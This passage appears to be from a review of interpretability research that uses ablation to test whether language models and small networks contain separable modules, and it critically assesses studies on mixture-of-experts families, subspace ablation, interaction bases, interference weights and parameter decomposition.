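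These figures are accuracies on tasks the researchers had fine-tuned the model for. Zhang and colleagues also report one result in cross-entropy loss, for a small model trained from scratch to fill in missing words. Its loss rose from 2.88 to 3.02 nats when the router chose which half of the blocks to run, and to 2.95 when the blocks were chosen by their actual activity. The experiment did not test randomly chosen blocks for comparison.

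In a smaller T5 model, the router chose some blocks for over 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%, which suggests a shared core and more specialised blocks. The approach depends on neurons that output exact zeros. The language model BERT uses a smoother activation function, so the researchers had to switch it to ReLU and train the model further before dividing it into blocks.

### Specialised blocks in T5 and Switch Transformer

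In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), several of the same researchers tested whether such blocks specialise. They compared T5, divided into blocks after training, with Switch Transformer, a similar model built with experts from the start. They defined 576 narrow yes-or-no problems in three groups: 529 about word meanings, 39 about types of fact, and eight drawn from language benchmarks. For each problem, they found the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activity best predicted the answer. They counted a block as specialised in a group of problems if it contained significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance.

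In Switch Transformer, 35.4% of experts were specialised in word meanings, 26.0% in facts and 21.9% in benchmark tasks. When the researchers divided the same neurons into blocks at random, 22.6%, 5.2% and 0.3% of the blocks passed the same tests. The test for specialisation treats the 529 problems as independent, but one neuron can predict the answers to many of them. The evidence of specialisation is the difference from random blocks, which was large for facts and benchmark tasks and modest for word meanings.

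Zhang and colleagues also disturbed blocks, which is closer to ablation. They divided each T5 layer into 96 blocks and, in the last four layers, added random noise to the blocks whose neurons best predicted the benchmark answers. Disturbing 10% of the blocks in these layers, or about 3% of the model's total, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of guessing. Above 6%, disturbing blocks lowered accuracy more than disturbing the same number of top-ranked single neurons. They conclude that the neurons in a block cooperate.

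The best set of individually chosen neurons must do at least as much damage as any set of blocks of the same total size, so ranking neurons one at a time must have missed damaging combinations that the blocks included. The neurons in a block may work together, or they may be redundant. A method that groups similar neurons will put near-copies in the same block, and disturbing them all at once leaves no backup. The experiment is also only weak evidence of selectivity, because accuracy also fell on benchmarks that weren't used to choose the blocks.

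In one experiment, Switch Transformer's router was restricted to certain experts in the last four layers and the model was fine-tuned. It averaged 74.45 on seven tasks with only specialised experts and 72.78 with an equal number of others, compared with 73.23 for the unrestricted model. Because the model was fine-tuned, this small difference is weak evidence of what the experts could do beforehand.

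### Finding modules without labels

The methods so far divide one layer at a time. In 2026, Yu, Li and colleagues, in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, searched for modules that run through all the layers, without telling the search which skills to look for. They recorded the average size of each neuron's output on each text and rescaled it to make neurons comparable. The search then divided the neurons and the texts at the same time into *K* matched groups. If *U*ₖ is the *k*th group of neurons and *S*ₖ the matching group of texts, it maximises

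(average activity of neurons on their matching texts) × *K* / Σₖ 1/(|*U*ₖ||*S*ₖ|).

The first factor rewards groups of neurons that are active on the same texts. The second penalises very small groups, which would otherwise score well. The search moves each neuron in turn to the group that raises the score most, then does the same for each text, and repeats until no neuron or text moves.

Yu and colleagues applied this to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The longer version of their paper, *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), reports using 8,400 texts in seven categories, such as coding, translation and ethics, with 1,400 held out for testing. To test the modules, they trained a simple classifier to predict a text's category from the average activity of each of the *K* modules. With 15 modules in the largest model, the classifier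 was right on 82.4% of the held-out texts, compared with 79.1% for modules from a standard clustering method and 14% for guessing.

This shows that the modules respond to different kinds of text, but not that they are decoupled, as the paper claims. The paper reports no ablation and no random grouping. Lange and colleagues found that in small networks, neurons that are active together need not have similar effects. The method also puts every neuron in exactly one module, so it would split a shared core across modules if the model had one.

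The module names also need care. A language model read the texts that activated each module most and summarised what they had in common. One summary was "Short, Direct Queries", and that module seems to appear in the paper's plot of layers as "Information Retrieval". The length of the texts alone might explain this group. A next step would be to switch off one module at a time and measure the loss on all seven categories, with matched random groups as controls.

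### Six families of experts in Command A+

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) did test selectivity, on a much larger model, Cohere's open model Command A+. It has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them per token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router chooses eight of 128 experts, and one additional expert always runs.

The researchers first recorded which experts the router used for different kinds of text. For each of three languages (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) and three skills (maths, code and general reasoning), they chose a family of 16 experts that the router favoured most for that text relative to other text. They fixed the six families and their expected roles before removing anything. To switch off a family, they set its experts' router scores to minus infinity in every mixture-of-experts layer. The router then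 picked eight of the remaining experts for each token, so the rise in loss depends partly on how good the substitutes were.

Under the pre-registered rule, a family counted as a module if removing it raised the loss on its own kind of text by more than a threshold, and raised the loss on any other kind by at most a third as much. The threshold was the average rise from removing random sets of 16 experts, plus two standard deviations. A stricter rule used 95% confidence intervals, calculated by resampling the test items. The lower bound of the rise on the family's own text had to exceed the threshold, and the upper bound of the largest rise on other text had to be less than a third of that lower bound.

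The main results for languages use Wikipedia articles, which played no part in choosing the families. The rises are in nats.

| Family | Rise on own text | Limit from random experts | Largest side effect | Looser rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
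| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | Fail | Fail |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Three of the six families passed the looser rule, and only Arabic passed the strict one. Removing the Arabic family raised the loss on Arabic from about 2.1 to 3.9 nats. The paper's headline result of one module in six uses the strict rule, although the pre-registered plan specified the looser one.

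The number of families that pass depends heavily on the threshold. Spanish passed the looser rule by 0.002 nats, and code missed it by 0.009. Two families would have passed if the side-effect limit had been 0.3 of the main effect instead of a third, and four would have passed at 0.4.

The results also depended on the text. The Spanish family looked clearly selective on FLORES-200, a set of translated passages, but only borderline on Wikipedia, where removing it raised the loss on Arabic. Salomone and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Spanish and Arabic families share two experts or because their functions are entangled.

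Spanish and maths may simply be more selective than the strict verdict suggests, because the rule doesn't subtract the general damage that comes from losing any 16 experts. Removing the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, which is within the limit of 0.64 for random experts. Removing the maths family raised the loss on general reasoning by 0.08, also within the random limit of 0.19.

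The maths family looked selective under the looser rule when judged by the likelihood of the correct solution, but not when judged by accuracy, because removing it lowered the maths score by 16 percentage points and the general reasoning score by 11. The maths test had only 25 problems, so the 16-point drop is four problems. Removing the code family left accuracy on 60 programming problems unchanged but raised the loss on the text of those problems by 1.29 nats, and on maths problems by 0.62. The code family clearly helps the model predict code, but 60 problems are too few to tell whether it helps the model solve programming problems.

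The first runs used a version of the model with its expert weights compressed to 4 bits, which might have blurred real differences between experts. The researchers repeated the ablations at 16-bit precision, and again only Arabic passed the strict rule, with a rise in loss of 1.81 nats. Spanish went from just passing the looser rule to just failing it.

The other check was a positive control on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier researchers had reported separate experts for languages and tasks. The top experts for two languages overlapped by 0.60, and those for a language and a task by 0.19. In Command A+, the corresponding overlaps were 0.49 and 0.40. The Qwen result shows that the routing analysis can find separate groups where they exist. But it measures only overlap between sets of experts, so it doesn't show that the ablation test would detect a known module. The study also had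 no negative control (a model known to lack modules), so it is unclear how often the test finds a module that isn't there. Arabic's large margin makes a false positive less likely there.

The researchers suggest that Arabic separates easily because it has its own script and vocabulary, whereas maths and code share reasoning steps. But Chinese also has its own script, and it failed both rules by a wide margin. Any explanation of what makes a family separable is a guess, because there was only one clear success.

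They also masked up to 32 of the experts that the router used across the widest range of text. The general reasoning score fell by about 11 points, no more than when they removed the 16 maths experts. Heavy use didn't reliably indicate that an expert was important, as in Engmann and colleagues' audit.

### What block ablation adds, and who draws the blocks

Removing a block can reveal damage that a ranking of single units misses, as it did in the T5 experiment. Blocks also make controls practical, because random sets of 16 are easy to draw from 128 experts, while a model's neurons can be grouped in far too many ways to sample well.

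Each result from removing whole blocks applies only to one set of boundaries. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developers choose the number and size of experts, and training determines what each one contains. An expert might hold half of one skill and a third of another. Salomone and colleagues added more boundaries by grouping experts into families. They appear to have used the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, although expert 30 in one layer may be unrelated to expert 30 in the next. If so, the families only roughly match whatever modules exist, which makes Arabic's success more impressive and the other failures less informative.

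Another possible weakness of these blocks is that they are all grouped by which inputs activate a unit, not by what the unit does to the output. MoEfication groups neurons that are active together, Yu and colleagues' method groups neurons that are active on the same texts, and the families in Command A+ come from routing. An experimenter could instead remove single experts in each layer, measure the rise in loss on every kind of text, and group the experts with similar effects. If families formed this way on half of the data still failed on the other half, that would be much stronger evidence against modules made of whole experts.

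## Removing directions, connections and parameter components

Most experiments on pretrained models so far switched off neurons or experts. Separate computations can share neurons and differ only in the directions they use, so an experimenter can instead remove directions, the connections between them, or parts of the weight matrices.

### Searching for separate subspaces

Saha and colleagues test their three nested definitions of modularity by looking for separate neurons or separate subspaces (sets of directions). They learn a matrix *Q* that converts a layer's activity **h** into new coordinates,

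**z** = *Q***h**,

and divide these coordinates into one group for task A, one for task B and a residual for everything else. For separate neurons, *Q* can only reorder the coordinates. A rotation can also mix them, and a general linear map can stretch and shear the space as well, up to a limit.

The clearest tests use recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps. The researchers train *Q* together with two simple readouts. One readout has to perform task A from the first group of coordinates alone, and the other has to perform task B from the second group. They then run the original network on new trials. At every time step they convert its activity to the new coordinates, set one group to zero, convert back and let the network continue. The result is a dissociation score:

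score = smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy − larger of the two unintended drops.

Negative scores count as zero. A high score requires each ablation to harm its own task a lot and the other task very little.

The main networks have 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks with over 95% accuracy. The two tasks compared here are pointing away from a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli. The networks differ in their activation function, which is either tanh or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

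| What the experimenters removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better choice of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Removing only neurons would make one network look modular and the other not, although both can do the same tasks and have largely separate subspaces for them. In the softplus network, the linear map did slightly worse than the rotation. The search for a linear map must have missed the best one, because every rotation is also an allowed linear map.

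In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal for which one to report. Separate neurons and rotations did not give a score much above zero at any subspace size, but linear maps did. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion subspace | 50.8 | 83.6 |
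| Colour subspace | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Residual | 72.4 | 72.0 |

These averages give a score of 0.28 on a scale that runs to 1. Each question has only two answers, so a network that guesses still gets 50% right, and reducing the network to guessing lowers its accuracy by only 37 points. A perfect separation could therefore reasonably be expected to score about 0.37, and 0.28 is about three quarters of that.

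Removing the residual lowered performance by about 15 points on both tasks. Saha and colleagues infer that the residual holds information the tasks share, or a backup copy of that information. The two subspaces are selective, but the experiment doesn't establish that either is sufficient for its task without the rest of the network's activity.

The researchers also tried a simpler method on these networks, which finds the single direction that best predicts the motion evidence and another that best predicts the colour evidence. The two directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation in the evidence. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so a network can carry information along a direction without depending on it.

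This is a problem for the results on vision and language models, because those experiments involve no ablation. For vision, Saha and colleagues redrew 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles. They trained *Q* to place pictures with the same content close together in one subspace and pictures with the same style close together in the other. They then looked up the nearest neighbours of 10,000 new pictures in each subspace. In Swin-Base, an image classifier, when *Q* was a linear map, the style subspace returned 16.1 times as many style matches as the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 for a rotation and 1.1 for a reordering of neurons. For content matches, the content subspace returned 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0 times as many as the style subspace. Most other classifiers followed the same pattern, but the ResNet family showed little separation with any kind of map.

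The language experiments separate grammar from meaning in a model's average activity over a sentence. The researchers trained *Q* on 3,900 sentences, each matched with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same grammar but different words. For each test sentence, they checked whether a subspace could pick out one paraphrase from 70 grammatical matches, or one grammatical match from 70 paraphrases. Selectivity is the right subspace's success rate minus the wrong one's, divided by the right one's. In Pythia-410M, it was 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning when *Q* could only reorder neurons. A rotation raised these to 0.85 and 0.67, and a linear map gave 0.94 and 0.66.

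The paper's abstract describes content and style, and grammar and meaning, as dissociating under ablation, but the paper later names an ablation test of these models as a natural next step. An observer can read grammar and meaning from different subspaces, but it remains open whether the model uses them separately.

### Can a flexible map invent a separation?

For a layer of 256 neurons, *Q* has 65,536 entries, so it could separate two tasks by fitting chance patterns in the data.

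The map could also separate directions that are almost identical. A map's condition number is the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest, which is 1 for a rotation. Making two directions perpendicular requires a condition number of about 1.7 if they start 60° apart, and about 115 if they start 1° apart. Some of the vision maps reached about 10,000, which is enough for directions about a hundredth of a degree apart. Any noise would make such directions hard to distinguish in a later layer. Saha and colleagues report that most of their maps were much less extreme and that separation appeared over a wide range of condition numbers, so the extreme maps are a reason to check the condition number rather than to dismiss the results.

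In the networks for motion and colour, the learned maps scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random control maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for control maps trained on shuffled answers. Stretching alone therefore doesn't create the effect. Neither control is very demanding, though, because a random subspace rarely carries much of either task, and shuffled answers leave the map with nothing real to learn.

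Pairs of tasks that share a computation provide a better control. In one pair, the first task was to choose the stronger stimulus, and the second was the same but with a delay between the stimuli. Even with the best settings, the linear map scored only 0.052 on this pair in the softplus network and 0.000 in the tanh network. When the second task added a signal about which stimuli to attend to, the scores were 0.048 and 0.002. The map was just as flexible as before and was fitted to real tasks, but it produced almost no separation.

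These results show that the method can return a negative answer, but not how it treats unrelated tasks that a network happens to have entangled. Testing this would require a network built so that two unrelated tasks depend on the same intermediate result.

### Cutting connections in the Local Interaction Basis

Saha and colleagues' method requires someone to name two tasks in advance. In 2024, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to find suitable directions without naming any. Their method, described in *The Local Interaction Basis*, looks for directions that each affect as few directions in the next layer as possible:

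1. Record a layer's activity over a dataset and find its principal components, the directions along which the activity varies most. Drop those with almost no variation and rescale the others to have equal variance.
2. Working backwards from the last layer, calculate how strongly each direction affects the directions in the next layer on every input. Rotate the axes to line up with the strongest effects, drop directions with almost no effect, and scale the rest by their effect.
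3. Score each connection between a direction in one layer and a direction in the next.
4. Remove connections, starting with the lowest score, until the accuracy or loss reaches a set limit.
5. Divide the directions into groups so that strong connections mostly fall inside the groups.

The score in step 3 comes from a method called integrated gradients. If *f*ⱼ is the activity along direction *j*, and *F*ᵢ is the resulting activity along direction *i* in the next layer, then the score for one input is

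*A*ᵢⱼ = *f*ⱼ × (average of ∂*F*ᵢ/∂*f*ⱼ as the layer's activity grows from zero to its actual value).

For example, if *F*ᵢ were 3*f*ⱼ, *A*ᵢⱼ would be 3*f*ⱼ. The overall score is the root mean square of *A*ᵢⱼ over the dataset, so positive and negative effects don't cancel.

Removing the connection from direction *j* to direction *i* is more precise than removing a unit, because *j* should stop affecting *i* but still affect everything else. The experimenter calculates the next layer twice, once normally and once with direction *j* set to zero. They take the value of direction *i* from the second calculation and all other values from the first, then run the remaining layers on the combined result.

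An experimenter could test modularity very directly by cutting every connection between two proposed modules, leaving both modules running, and measuring the rise in loss. The Apollo researchers instead measured sparsity by removing the lowest-scoring connections, wherever they were in the network.

For step 5, they used the Leiden algorithm, a standard way to find communities in a graph. These are groups whose internal connections are stronger than expected if each direction's total connection strength were spread at random. They weighted a connection with score *E* by ln(*E*/ε), where ε is the smallest score needed to keep the accuracy high. A connection with a score of 100ε therefore counts only twice as much as one with a score of 10ε.

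The researchers first tested the algorithm on five transformers trained to add modulo 113. A good method should produce roughly one group for each frequency the network uses. The algorithm did so in one transformer, but the researchers had picked the clearest of the five and adjusted a setting that controls group size. The groups in the other transformers were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the algorithm did not find modules reliably. A failure to find modules in a network whose structure is unknown is therefore hard to interpret.

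The method did better on small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. About 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. One direction in each layer accounted for most of the classifiers' ability to tell animals from vehicles. However, the classifiers were weak, so they may have had little structure to find. Their accuracy was 47% to 48%, compared with about 41% for a linear classifier on the pixels.

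In GPT-2-small, the researchers removed 80% to 95% of a layer's connections before the loss rose by 0.1 nats. Two neighbouring layers with 768 directions each have about 590,000 possible connections, so the remaining 5% to 20% is still roughly 30,000 to 120,000 connections. Using the principal components alone, without step 2, gave nearly the same result. The directions were hard to interpret, and the researchers found no evidence of modules in the graph.

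The researchers suspected they had wrongly assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. With superposition, a layer can represent several thousand features in 768 dimensions, and no rotation or rescaling of the 768 axes can give each feature its own axis.

They also point out that the procedure works only if a connection's score is a good guide to its importance. If an important connection has a low score, the search removes it early and keeps less important ones. The groups come from the same scores, so poor scores would affect them too. The GPT-2 result is therefore evidence against modules in this basis, as measured with these scores, but only weak evidence about the network itself.

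### Large connections that do nothing

A connection can have a large effect on the next layer and hardly any on the model's predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), three Anthropic researchers studied such cases in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP with 4,096 learned features, keeping a correction for what the features failed to reproduce, and calculated the direct connections among the model's tokens, text positions, features and outputs. They call these connections virtual weights because each is a product of several weight matrices and isn't stored in the model. The 2.9 million parameters expand into 331 million virtual weights.

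Many of these connections are interference weights, side effects of fitting a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens into a residual stream with 256 dimensions. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.06, where 1 means identical, and the closest of 4,096 random directions to any given one would overlap with it by about 0.2. A token that raises the probability of one continuation will therefore also slightly raise or lower the probabilities of many unrelated ones.

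The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It remains in the model because other parts make the probability of "utions" so low that the connection has little effect.

A score based on the effect on the next layer, such as the one in the Local Interaction Basis, would probably rate this connection highly, since "IN" really does raise the logit of "utions" every time it appears. The Anthropic researchers instead measure how far a connection changes the output probabilities, which they call its effectiveness. For a connection that adds an amount *a* to the logit of one token, whose probability is *p*, this is approximately

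effectiveness = ½ E[*a*² *p*(1 − *p*)],

where E is the average over the data. It estimates, in nats, how far the model's predictions with the connection differ from its predictions without it. Suppose one connection adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3, and another adds 4 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million. The second connection is four times as large, but the first is about 13,000 times as effective.

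Effectiveness doesn't reveal whether the change is for the better. For that, the researchers use helpfulness, the average rise in cross-entropy loss when they ablate the connection. For the same kind of connection, the change in loss on a single prediction is

ln(1 − *p*(1 − e^(−*a*))) + *a* if the token is the right answer,

and the same expression without the final *a* if it isn't. With *a* = 1 and *p* = 0.3, removing the connection raises the loss by 0.79 nats when the token is right and lowers it by 0.21 nats when the token is wrong. If the token is right 30% of the time, the connection's helpfulness is 0.09 nats. If it is right only 10% of the time, its helpfulness is −0.11, so the model would do better without it. The effectiveness is about 0.1 nats in both cases, because it depends only on what the model predicts and not on what comes next.

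The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful ones were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful connections were mixed at moderate effectiveness, and the least effective ones did almost nothing. A connection's size was a much less consistent guide to whether it helped. The largest connections of a feature for Chinese text were helpful, but those of a feature for French word endings pointed to Arabic characters.

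The same article contains an ablation-loss curve in which the units are connections. The researchers removed the least effective connections first and measured the loss on text they had not used to score them. Removing 45% raised the loss by only 0.0001 nats, removing 70% raised it by 0.011, and removing 85% raised it by 0.070. Removing the smallest connections first raised the loss far more at every level. The weakness that the Apollo researchers acknowledged can therefore change a curve a great deal, at least in this model.

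Even with the better score, the model remained dense. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, nearly half (47.6%) were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that keeping 99% of the total helpfulness would require 13.6% of the connections, or about 45 million, some 15 times the number of parameters in the model. Keeping 90% would require about 8 million. They suspect that the problem is using tokens and features as the basis, and that a better basis would let them discard far more connections. They didn't test whether the remaining connections fall into groups.

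Connections can also be large and useful on their own but cancel when combined. One feature is active mainly on newlines in computer code, yet its largest positive connections come from positions in the text. Position is connected to the feature by two paths, one direct and one through attention, and their contributions almost exactly cancel. A graph based on either path alone would show a strong link between position and the feature, even though position hardly affects it.

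If two proposed modules appear to have a strong connection, the experimenter should remove it and measure the loss before concluding that they depend on each other. Cutting all the connections between them at once is safer than adding up their separate effects. In the sample, for instance, the harmful connections would together raise the whole model's loss by roughly 0.5 nats if their effects added up, but experimenters should not expect removing them all to lower the loss by that much.

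### Splitting the weights themselves

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) divide the weight matrices into parts instead of using the layer's axes. Their method is called VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition. They applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on part of the Pile. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published the work in May.

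They write each weight matrix as a sum of much simpler matrices, called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ Σ **u**_c **v**_cᵀ.

A subcomponent measures how much of the direction **v** its input contains and writes that amount along the direction **u**. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition, unlike the Local Interaction Basis.

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. VPD searches for one in which only a few subcomponents matter for any token and the experimenter can switch off the others. A separate network learns to predict the importance *g* of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a number *m* between *g* and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from fully on to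 fully off.

Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their predicted importances together. It penalises changes in the model's predictions, high importances, and subcomponents that matter for many tokens. It also keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original matrix, and a leftover term makes up the difference. Training doesn't reward masks that happen to produce the right answer, because it compares the altered model's predictions with the intact model's, not with the correct answers.

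The method started with 38,912 subcomponents for 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 of them mattered for at least one token, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. The table gives the cross-entropy loss in nats without the leftover term. The last column gives the share of the original model's training that would have produced the same loss.

| Subcomponents running | Loss | Share of training |
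|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Switching off every subcomponent with a predicted importance of zero raised the loss by 0.23 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about a fifth. This is a small rise for an ablation that covers the whole network except the embeddings (the matrices that convert tokens to and from the residual stream), but it leaves the model with the loss it had after about an eighth of its training. The supposedly unimportant subcomponents must do something collectively, because the loss is 0.10 nats lower when they run at random strengths than when they are off.

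Subcomponents also correspond poorly to attention heads. In the second layer, one pair of subcomponents uses several heads to make the model attend to the tokens just before the current one. Braun and colleagues found that ablating one member of this pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, whereas ablating other subcomponents of the same type had little effect. Removing one head at a time would damage only part of this computation, along with parts of others.

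### Random and adversarial ablations

Braun and colleagues require the predictions to hold under any combination of partial ablations of the unimportant subcomponents, to rule out the kind of cancellation that can mislead a search for circuits. VPD can't check every combination, so it tests some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones.

Random tests alone can miss large effects. Suppose that 200 supposedly unimportant subcomponents form 100 pairs, and that in each pair one adds 0.3 to the logit of the right answer and the other subtracts 0.3. With all of them on or all of them off, the logit doesn't change. If each runs at a random strength between 0 and 1, most of the effects cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 1. An adversary can switch off the 100 that help and leave on the 100 that hurt, which lowers the logit by 30.

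The requirement also makes it harder to invent subcomponents that the network doesn't have. Without it, a method could split one general part into many narrow ones, each for a particular kind of input, and keep only one running each time. If the others can be turned back on at any strength, their outputs add up and ruin the prediction. Braun and colleagues tested this by giving VPD half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. It used about the same number each time, whereas two other methods that break a network into learned features used more when more were available. The number of parts therefore doesn't seem to depend on a setting the experimenter chose, which is useful for any later search for modules.

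The finished decomposition failed under a thorough adversarial search for a damaging combination. The table shows the average gap, in nats, between the altered and intact models' predictions after different numbers of search steps.

| Steps | Gap from the intact model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a gap of at most 10.8 nats. So after 160 steps the altered model is much worse than uniform guessing, even though the adversary may alter only what VPD has marked as less than fully important.

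It is hard to know how much this matters. As with circuits, a strong enough adversary might break even a faithful decomposition, in this case by combining thousands of tiny effects that would never coincide in normal use. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. That seems right, but the acceptable number of steps is then a matter of judgement, like the acceptable rise in loss on an ordinary curve. Running the same attack on a network whose parts are known and correctly divided would show how large a gap to expect from a good decomposition.

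VPD also leaves largely open whether a network has modules, because sparsity and modularity are different properties. The invented network S used only half of its units on each input and had no modules. Braun and colleagues assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and say that it could not otherwise be called modular, but the frequency clusters in modular addition are distinct parts that contribute to every answer. A low loss with 205 subcomponents running per token is strong evidence of sparsity, but it doesn't show whether the subcomponents that matter for Python differ from those that matter for French, or whether either set could work without the other.

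The connections between subcomponents won't resolve this on their own, because they pass through the same crowded residual stream. Research on interference weights predicts similar interference in these connections.

Braun and colleagues developed a way to cluster subcomponents into larger components, but they rarely used it because single subcomponents were usually easy enough to interpret. These clusters would be natural candidates for modules. An experimenter could switch off one cluster at a time, record the loss on several kinds of text, and compare the results with those for random clusters with the same number of subcomponents from each matrix. The code is public and the model is small, so the experiment should take fairly little work and compute.
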